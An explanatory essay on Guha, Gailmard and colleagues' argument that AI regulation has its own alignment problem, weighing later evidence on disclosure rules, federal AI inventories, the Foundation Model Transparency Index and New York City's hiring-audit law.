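# Lindsey Gailmard and Co-authors on Whether AI Disclosure Rules and Third-Party Audits Can Work

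## What is the "regulatory alignment problem"?

Eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford University, gave the name "regulatory alignment problem" to a fault they see in popular proposals for regulating artificial intelligence. A rule can fail to reduce the harm that prompted it. It can also reduce that harm but undermine something else people value, without its drafters acknowledging the tradeoff. The name plays on the "AI alignment problem", the worry that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

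Guha, Lawrence and colleagues introduced the term in a short policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, in November 2023. They published the full argument in an 85-page article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, in the George Washington Law Review in December 2024. The lead authors, Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence, were students when the brief came out, Guha in law and computer science and Lawrence in law and public policy. Their co-authors include several computer scientists, a former justice of California's supreme court, and Daniel Ho, the law professor who directs Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab).

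Lindsey Gailmard is a social scientist at that lab. Her biography there, Stanford RegLab's *Lindsey Gailmard*, lists her subject as political management of the bureaucracy, roughly how presidents and legislators get government agencies to do what they want. She earned her doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and then worked with Ho as a postdoctoral researcher. The publications on her university profile, Stanford's *Lindsey Anne Gailmard*, include papers on how presidents remove officials and how Congress intervenes in veterans' appeals. That background bears most directly on the half of the AI argument about whether agencies could carry out the rules people want to give them.

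In 2023, several prominent people wanted to give regulators broad new powers. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the Senate that Congress should set safety standards for AI, require independent audits and create an agency to license the most advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", and joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in proposing a commission with licensing powers over the dominant technology platforms. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed a framework that included an oversight body, licences, registration, audits and public disclosures.

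The people calling for AI regulation agreed less than they seemed to, because they were afraid of different things. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds of harm, from inaccurate software and biased bail decisions to job losses and global catastrophe. Different fears can lead to conflicting policies on computing power, which AI developers need in vast amounts. Someone worried about pollution would tax it, someone worried about human extinction would restrict access to it, and someone worried that a few companies will own the industry would subsidise it for everyone else.

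### Four kinds of rule

The authors examine the four proposals they met most often.

- **Disclosure** obliges those who build or use an AI system to tell the public something about it, such as how well it performs or what data went into it.
- **Registration** obliges them to give such information to the government, sometimes with a ban on using unregistered systems.
- **Licensing** forbids an activity, such as developing or releasing a certain kind of model, until the government has approved it.
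- **Auditing** requires an auditor to verify that a system meets a law, a standard or accepted good practice, as New York City does for software used in hiring.

These four categories formally differ in who sees the information, whether an official has to approve anything, and whether the duty comes before or after a product goes on sale, but they overlap in practice. A registry becomes a disclosure rule once the agency publishes its contents. A duty to publish a system's scores on set tests serves much of the purpose of an audit, and if the government must review audits before a product's release, it has in effect created a licence. Even disclosure, supposedly the mildest of the four, can shut small firms out of the market if complying costs enough. A bill's label is therefore a poor guide to what the bill would do, and the authors advise starting from the problem that needs solving and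 considering the category later.

### Rules that miss the harm

The first part of the regulatory alignment problem is regulatory mismatch, a term the authors take from a 1982 book by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. They picture regulation as a chain in which lawmakers turn a value into an objective and companies turn that objective into behaviour. A mismatch is a break in this chain. The authors also call it vertical misalignment because the article's diagram shows each chain as a column.

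A rule can fail at the last step, when a company implements it. For example, a law might require differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. If the company chooses how much noise to add, it could comply with the law while adding too little to protect anyone.

In the article's main example, the misalignment occurs earlier, between the value and the objective. The example begins in 2010, when the biologist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and newspapers ran worried stories about amateurs making viruses at home. These fears mostly did not come true, and a later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most hobbyists were still learning the basics. The authors noticed the same alarm in 2023, after researchers at the Massachusetts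 Institute of Technology (MIT) had students without scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The MIT team concluded that such models would soon make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, and proposals to ban, restrict, register or license language models drew on reports like theirs.

To see what the chatbots had added, Guha and colleagues compare the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia passages in an appendix and find the two substantially similar. If a model mostly repeats what a library holds, restricting it does little to reduce the danger, and a determined person can turn to a smaller model or a commercial one. Making a weapon also takes a laboratory and materials. Guha and colleagues expected AI models to multiply faster than laboratories or materials, which would make the physical side easier to control. Making biological weapons is already illegal, and they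 argue that investigating laboratories and contractors outside the existing safeguards may prevent more harm than a rule about software.

The comparison with 2010 is weak, since one false alarm is little evidence that the next will also be false. The argument about what a model adds is better, but it depends on a quantity that the authors could only call unclear. There are now some measurements. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working out a series of tasks alone. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. The AI group tended to get further before getting stuck, and the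 researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat harmful to 2.6 times. With only nine finishers, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion.

Results are very different for tasks done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

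Together, the two results give the authors about half of the evidence they need. In mid-2025 the physical work was still the hard part for a beginner, which is a reason to watch laboratories. But both studies used ordinary internet access as the baseline, and on written problems the models helped much more than internet access alone. The objection that Wikipedia already has all this information no longer holds, as it did for the chatbots of 2023. The models in the laboratory trial are also well over a year old.

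AI developers have already acted on the possibility. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That article announces the broadest review of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), which has contributions from more than 100 experts. Better tests may be slow to come. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the review's warning that researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties.

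The case for tightening control of laboratories holds up, but doing so instead of restricting models looks harder to justify than it did in 2023. The authors did allow that biosecurity might justify limits on future versions of the most advanced models.

### Rules that trade one value for another

A rule can achieve its goal and still cause harm elsewhere. Gailmard and co-authors call this value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, because the problem arises between columns of the diagram.

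Their example is a conflict between privacy and fairness. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, American federal agencies follow a principle of data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal information than the job needs. An agency that never asks people their race has less data to leak or misuse, but it also has no direct way of finding out whether it turns down Black applicants more often than white ones. Guha and colleagues report that when an executive order on racial justice directed agencies to look for such disparities, 21 of 25 pointed to data problems that got in the way, though privacy law may not have been to blame in every case. Each rule is reasonable and does what its drafters wanted, but together they stop the government from checking itself for bias.

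Congress could resolve this conflict, for example by letting agencies hold demographic data only for testing. It would have to decide that a fairness check is worth some loss of privacy, and say so. The authors think lawmakers avoid this kind of choice when they demand AI that is accurate, private, fair, transparent and explainable all at once.

### Two tests of feasibility

Mismatch and value conflict concern what happens if everyone obeys. The authors also ask whether anyone can, and they split that into two tests.

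A rule is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed method for doing what it requires. Sometimes no reliable method exists. For example, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework mentions watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as machine-made, but when the paper was written, experts disputed whether these could work reliably for text. Other rules can be met in too many ways. "Fairness" has many mathematical definitions, some of which cannot all be satisfied at once, so a law that only requires software to be "fair" leaves the choice of definition to whoever writes it.

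A rule also fails the same test if regulators cannot define which systems it covers. Many proposals single out "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, by their size, the computing power used to train them, or a test score. One suggested threshold was 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could get around a computing limit by building several models just under it and combining their outputs. Smaller models also keep improving, so a size threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time.

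Institutional feasibility means whether the government has the staff, knowledge and authority to run the scheme. Even registration, which seems clerical, requires someone to check that the filings are true. Sponsors of clinical trials, for example, must report their results to a federal database or risk penalties of thousands of dollars a day, yet one study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation, and officials avoided punishing anyone. The detailed cases on disclosure and audits raise the same question, because an agency has to know what to ask companies to disclose and whether to believe an auditor.

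The shortage of people is severe for AI. The brief and the article both put the share of new AI PhDs who go into government at under 1%, a figure the article dates to 2022. Stanford HAI's more recent *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 1.96% for the United States and Canada in 2024, up from a low of 0.7% in 2021. That was nine people in the underlying survey, compared with 288 who went to industry. New PhDs are a crude measure of what an agency can do, since it can also hire engineers without doctorates, borrow academics or pay contractors. Still, nine a year would be few for the eight or more federal agencies that already regulate some use of AI.

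The authors deliberately do not consider whether Congress could pass a given rule or whether regulators could survive the politics of enforcing it. They call this an important caveat, since laws are often clumsy because the clumsy version had the votes. The omission matters most for the argument about mismatch. Better oversight of laboratories may well be preferable on the merits to a rule about language models. But if the laboratory bill cannot pass and the AI bill can, a legislator has to decide whether the AI bill is better than no bill, and it may be, even if it is flawed.

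## When does mandatory disclosure tell people anything useful?

Legislators who cannot agree on anything stronger can often agree on disclosure. Guha and colleagues give the example of face recognition by the police. Lawmakers have to agree that it does more harm than good before they can ban it, but they can make police departments report using it as long as they agree that the public should know.

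Disclosure also looks cheap to the agency at first, because the company collects, stores and publishes the information. Officials don't need to understand how a language model works, since they can demand everything "material" and leave the company to decide what that covers. But an agency that knows little about a system doesn't know what to ask, and companies object that the answers would expose trade secrets or their users' data. Catching false or missing statements takes auditors or whistleblowers, and the agency then has to pay for the kind of supervision it had hoped to avoid.

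### What companies can and cannot report

The authors sort disclosures by how much they cover.

- **Institution-level** disclosure describes how an organisation uses AI as a whole. A city's public register of the algorithms it runs is an example.
- **System-level** disclosure describes one product, such as the data that went into it or its scores on standard tests.
- **Prediction-level** disclosure concerns a single output. It might tell the reader that a machine produced the answer, why it gave that answer, or how confident it was.

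American lenders must already disclose something about individual predictions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give reasons when they refuse a loan.

Companies would find it hard to explain individual outputs of modern AI. A large platform's models may make millions of predictions a day, so explaining each one could cost too much. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, which differ in cost and in the kind of explanation they give, and there is little agreement on how to measure whether a model is interpretable at all. A company could choose whichever method it liked, and the customer would have no way of knowing whether the explanation was right.

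Forecasts are also difficult because developers may not know in advance which impacts will occur or how serious they will be. Federal guidelines for assessing algorithms still ask them to outline a project's potential impacts or risks. American securities law treats company forecasts as tentative and gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong. The authors favour collecting reports of harm that has already happened, which avoid this problem.

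### Three conditions for success

Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works best when it is understandable, actionable and verifiable. They draw on the work of Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, legal scholars who criticize mandated disclosure.

A disclosure has to avoid jargon and use standard terms so that people can understand it and compare products. It also has to be rare enough for people to notice. Californians ignore many of the cancer warnings around them, and Europeans click through cookie notices. Sometimes an expert can read a disclosure for other people, as when a doctor looks at the error rates of a diagnostic program and tells a patient what matters.

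A disclosure is actionable if it could change a choice the reader has to make. Fuel economy figures help someone choosing between two minivans, but rarely settle a choice between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. Gailmard and co-authors identify two moments when people make choices about AI: when they buy a system, and when they decide whether to follow its advice. A job applicant who learns that software will screen the application has neither choice, and can do little with the information except withdraw.

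At both moments, people need to know how well the system works. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer disclosing test results, including separate results for different groups of people, to disclosing training data. They add that researchers do not yet understand how training data shapes a model's behaviour. Galactica, a language model Meta released in 2022, was trained on carefully selected scientific publications, but it still produced plausible false science and biased text, much as models trained on the unfiltered web did. A buyer who had read only about its training data would have expected more accurate and less biased text.

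*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses two laws that ask for disclosure about training data, California's training-data transparency law and the European Union's AI Act. It cites a warning from Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without protecting consumers. That warning is fair for buyers and users, but which disclosure is better depends on who will read it. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books needs a list of sources, and a test score won't help her.

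Guha and colleagues worry most about verification. People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, and they reply that nobody checks most nutrition labels. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels gave up random sampling decades ago. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would "depend largely on the food industry". The labels may still have been accurate, and any laboratory can buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar. Outsiders cannot check a company's account of its training data this way, so the problem is probably worse for AI.

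Disclosure has worked best in the stock market, which has advantages that AI lacks. Shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts read long filings and publish views that move the share price, and investors who dislike the news can sell. Even there, the evidence is mixed on whether publication is enough. Gailmard and co-authors cite one study which found that the benefits of new accounting rules were concentrated in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. Another, by co-author Colleen Honigsberg, found that disclosure by hedge funds helped without such enforcement, but hedge funds have sophisticated customers. By analogy, disclosure might work reasonably well for a bank buying an AI system and badly for a member of the public using a chatbot.

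### The government's list of its own AI

Gailmard and co-authors' main case is a disclosure rule that the American government imposed on itself. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI. Compiling one was difficult. For an earlier survey, about thirty Stanford students had spent over a year tracking down uses across the government, where officials had very different ideas of what counted as AI. New York City had the same problem when it tried to examine its automated systems, and officials worried that rules would cover "every calculator and Excel document".

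At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses of AI published an inventory in the early rounds. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face scanning of travellers as AI, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, left the system out of its 2023 inventory. The department had added it by August 2024, after academics pointed out the omission. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

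Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies in the 2025 federal inventory of AI uses, up from 21 in 2023, and more than 3,600 uses. Some agencies have been late to take part. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although Congress had required inventories by law in 2022.

The reported totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Brookings puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% and counts 56 agencies. The rates differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentage implies one of about 2,130. The space agency NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased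 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started listing research projects it used to leave out.

Information about risk is still poor. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. According to Brookings, over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of this information. Agencies also decide for themselves which uses qualify. They reported 110 uses that would normally count as high-impact but that they had decided did not, and many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole. Friedler also noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs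 had published less about its safeguards than the year before.

The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and it does not account for AI introduced through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the federal tax agency, found that the agency's list was incomplete too.

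Homeland Security no longer relies on a definition to avoid disclosing its face recognition. Its January 2026 inventory shows extensive use by CBP and by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory has two entries for Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to identify people in the field, including citizens. CBP was using the app at the beginning of May 2025 and ICE got access on 20 May, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants Was Deployed Without Required Privacy Paperwork* (2026). The inventory entries with these details came out about eight months later, so even an accurate annual list can come too late for someone the app has misidentified.

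So the faults that Guha and colleagues described have shrunk but not gone away. I would not count the inventory as a failure, though,

 because outsiders found many of these gaps by reading it. The academics who caught the missing border system had a published list to check against. The condition of actionability, which the authors explain mostly through consumers and doctors, undervalues readers of this kind. A traveller can do little with an entry about face scanning, but a journalist or a congressional committee can do a good deal.

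### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can also do harm. Social media platforms have long argued that publishing how they filter posts would help people evade the filters. Openness may also help a company's rivals. Financial analysts have used freedom-of-information requests, which were meant for the public, to improve their stock predictions for healthcare companies. Requiring explanations could push developers towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate, although some computer scientists dispute that high-stakes decisions require this tradeoff. Requiring paperwork for every new version would delay repairs to faulty models. And when one government made petrol stations publish their prices, operators could coordinate more easily, which weakened competition, especially in poorer areas.

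In several experiments, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice. The people they advised felt more uncomfortable turning the advice down, and made worse decisions as a result. Guha and colleagues take this evidence from a 2011 paper by George Loewenstein, Daylian Cain and Sunita Sah.

These experiments show that disclosing a bias does not cancel it, but they apply only partly to AI. The advisers were people who changed their behaviour after disclosing a motive, whereas a diagnostic program does not give worse advice because its maker has published an error rate. The closer parallel is a company that becomes more willing to sell a flawed product after adding a warning to it, but the experiments did not test that.

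### Disclosure for a model with a thousand uses

Gailmard returned to the subject with a group that included Bommasani and Ho in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025). They ask what companies should disclose about fairness when the same model may summarise medical notes and screen job applications. Whether a model is fair depends on its use, so they specify what companies should find out and report without defining a fair result.

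Gailmard and co-authors divide disclosure duties between providers, which make a model available, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own operations. Providers should disclose who uses their models and in what fields. Without that information, providers and deployers can blame each other for a discriminatory result. The information also matters because a single biased model might cause the same person to be rejected for a job, a flat and a university place. Deployers should disclose what people use the system for, how it stores and uses their past conversations, and which social groups its users belong to.

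Raman and colleagues share the earlier article's doubts about judging a model by its training data. They also doubt that a provider can remove bias once and for all. A model altered never to produce racist language might be useless to historians and officials who want to find old property deeds that barred Black buyers.

The paper's main advance is its proposal that some information could go only to auditors and agencies, not to the public. This would include data on users' race or immigration status, under controls that separate the people who collect it from the people who analyse it. The proposal is a practical answer to the conflict between privacy and bias testing, but sharing such data would still be risky, and the paper acknowledges that some people cannot safely share their identity at all. Raman and colleagues are also wary of extending the federal inventory to private companies,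 because agencies have had trouble with it. They suggest starting with high-risk fields or voluntary standards. They give a few examples of companies that changed a product after bad publicity, but no trial of the disclosures they propose.

### What companies publish when they have a choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose, largely voluntarily. Three of Gailmard's co-authors have ties to the index. Bommasani and Liang help produce it, and Ho sits on its advisory board. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Of these, 34 cover inputs such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The team asked companies to report on themselves, gathered the information itself for six of the 13, and let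 companies respond before it settled the scores. Companies earn points for openness, so one with an unsafe model can still score well.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

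| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the fall in the average score since 2024 came from the index team making several questions harder and from four companies entering for the first time with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Transparency still declined. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for its model, which it had published a year earlier. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

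Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, and they took the top three places. This supports the authors' point about choice, since business customers can compare suppliers and ask awkward questions. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the sample included only four such companies and one of them, Amazon, had a middling score.

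The results give less support to the preference for test scores over training data. Developers tend to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory. A buyer relying on test scores therefore also needs to know something about the training data, which is one of the subjects companies publish least about.

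## Can AI systems be audited, and can the auditors be trusted?

An outside auditor could tell that buyer whether a model's training data included the test questions. A company that refuses to publish its training data might still let an auditor search it confidentially. Auditing earned most of its good reputation in accounting, and Guha and colleagues ask how much of that reputation carries over to AI.

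People mean different things by an "AI audit". In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system, as when a separate team at a bank checks the models its lending staff use. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a city agency tests software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is supposed to be independent of the company. Accountants call an auditor independent if the company pays it nothing except the audit fee. A stricter definition rules out the fee as well, which makes the audit something like a public inspection.

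Accounting also has two sets of rules that AI proposals tend not to distinguish. Reporting standards govern what a company measures and how, for example when a sale counts as revenue. Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the result. For a hiring program, a reporting standard would give the formula for bias, and an auditing standard would specify which applicants' records the auditor must see and how to handle gaps in them. Two honest auditors can measure different things if there is no reporting standard, and even with the same formula they can reach different answers if there is no auditing standard.

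### Agreeing on what to measure

Lawmakers want AI systems to be fair, robust and private, but an auditor needs something to count or look up. Guha and colleagues see risks in both vague and specific laws. A law that only forbids discrimination leaves each auditor to choose a definition of fairness. If the law names a single measure, a system can pass while being biased in some other way, and the company may improve its score on that measure by making the system less fair in a way that matters more. Each principle also needs its own evidence, so a company with good records on accuracy may have nothing to show an auditor about privacy.

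Fixed rules help once people agree on them. The article cites a study of financial audits in Belgium, where detailed rules reduced errors and made auditors more independent. But reaching agreement can take years of technical committee meetings, and sending one engineer costs over $300,000 a year by one estimate, which favours large companies.

Gailmard and co-authors draw a comparison with fingerprinting. The federal standards institute and the FBI began research on automated matching in 1967. A standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, and one that let different scanners exchange prints in 1993. American airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints from travellers until 2008. Counting all 41 years makes standards look slower than they were, because nobody was trying to fingerprint every visitor until after the attacks of September 2001. Seven years is the fairer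 figure, and it is still long for a technology with decades of research behind it.

International work on AI standards began in 2017, and the most usable results so far are standards for how companies manage AI. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published one for running an AI management system in 2023, and another for the firms that certify companies against it in 2025. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risk and follows them, but not that a particular model is accurate or fair.

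The European Union relies more on standards than anyone else. Its AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems and leaves two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the detail. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring, until December 2027 at the latest, to allow time to finish the standards. The final Act lets the makers of most high-risk software, including hiring tools, assess their own systems, although Guha and colleagues describe it as requiring third-party checks.

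Some systems are hard to audit whatever the standard. A hiring or credit program is fairly distinct, but a streaming service may run dozens of algorithms at once. An auditor could spend a lot of effort separating them even though the real concern is their combined effect. Requiring a new audit for every update would also cause the same delays as disclosure paperwork, for example when a platform is trying to stop its algorithms from spreading a video of a massacre. Gailmard and co-authors therefore want audit requirements limited to specific uses, without a new audit for each update.

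### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed a narrow rule of that kind in 2021. Local Law 144 covers software that helps decide who gets hired or promoted. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants at least ten business days before using the software. The city started enforcement on 5 July 2023, after delaying it twice to work out what the audit should contain.

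The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the software moves forward. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the software advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

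The familiar benchmark for this ratio is 0.8. Federal guidelines have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, though the federal employment commission calls this a rule of thumb. New York's law does not rely on the four-fifths rule to determine whether a tool discriminates, although Guha and colleagues write that it does. The 2023 rule contains no threshold, and its worked example of a program that scores "culture fit" includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women without comment. According to the city's question-and-answer sheet, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers need not take any specific action on the results. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can publish it and keep using the software, as far as this law is concerned.

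Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the number could matter in court. Rejected applicants normally struggle to find out how a hiring program treats different groups, and a published audit would give them some initial evidence, which also gives employers a reason not to publish one.

A hard threshold would also have had problems. In the city's other worked example, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more successful applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

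### What happened after the law took effect

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot see which employers use software the law covers, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same software, only one may have to audit it, depending on how each describes its own hiring.

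The penalties do little to change this. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. An employer with bad results might reasonably prefer to risk the fine, which may never be imposed.

The published audits are also less informative than they look. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected all 116 that the team could find up to November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. Wright's team had found that 96% of the ratios in its smaller set of audits were above 0.8. Both figures can be right because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

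Gaps in the data matter more than either figure. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and the calculations leave those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and the software rejected every one of them. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% could be. Neither percentage shows that the software discriminates, but a published ratio of 0.9 is much less reassuring when it may leave out hundreds of rejected applicants.

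Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, so the audit on a firm's website may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. Where there isn't enough real data, the rule allows test data and sets no requirements for it. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The city had specified what the audits must report but set few requirements for how to conduct them.

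The city did not catch these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller heard that the complaint should go to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under this law, and has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

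The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. That is a serious gap because applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools now.

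Guha and colleagues use New York mainly to show how hard it is to require audits before standards exist. Later evidence supports that point, and it supports the other half of their argument at least as much. The city eventually chose a measure that any competent analyst can calculate, but it then let employers decide whether the law applied to them and hardly checked those who said it did.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

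The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay their own private auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy.

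Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Guha and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the company doesn't pay them. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The checking, in which a second engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, may be hard to copy for AI. A second AI auditor would need an agreed measure and renewed access to the company's records. Auditor independence therefore depends partly on standards that don't exist yet.

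Two sellers of hiring software illustrate how a company can shape an audit when it chooses the auditor. HireVue advertised that its software had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited what the auditor examined, and people who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics claimed a "neutral third party" audit but framed the questions that the auditors asked. A buyer could not have learned from these audits whether either product was biased, though neither case shows that it was.

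Pymetrics also worked with a political strategy firm to get New York's law passed, recruiting seven co-sponsors and a network of supporting groups. A vendor that already has its own audit tool gains from a rule that requires audits, particularly one that lets the customer choose the auditor, though a law can still be good when a company that benefits has lobbied for it.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, describes how companies can obstruct audits. All but Xu later co-wrote the article with Gailmard. A company can demand to review an audit before publication, invoke trade secrets, or use paywalls and terms of service to keep testers out. Raji and colleagues also doubt that an auditor the company selects can ever be fully independent. New York's rule excludes anyone who helped build or distribute the software, works for the employer or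 vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer still picks and pays the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors.

Honest auditors can be unreliable too. In an earlier study by Ho, health inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial, but AI auditing has little training or peer review so far. Guha and colleagues note that accountants took decades to become a profession, and that the Enron fraud still happened.

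### Why not leave it to the government?

Guha and colleagues consider a public auditor unrealistic, although it would avoid the risk that companies influence the auditors they pay, and several bills in Congress have leaned towards one. Depending on how widely the law applied, a federal agency might have more systems than it could audit. The Federal Trade Commission, the most likely candidate, has experience in investigating companies and some AI expertise, but too few staff for a programme of that size. Guha and colleagues doubt that Congress would pay for more, since it once let the commission's funding lapse in a fight over advertising to children. Even with the money, the commission would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

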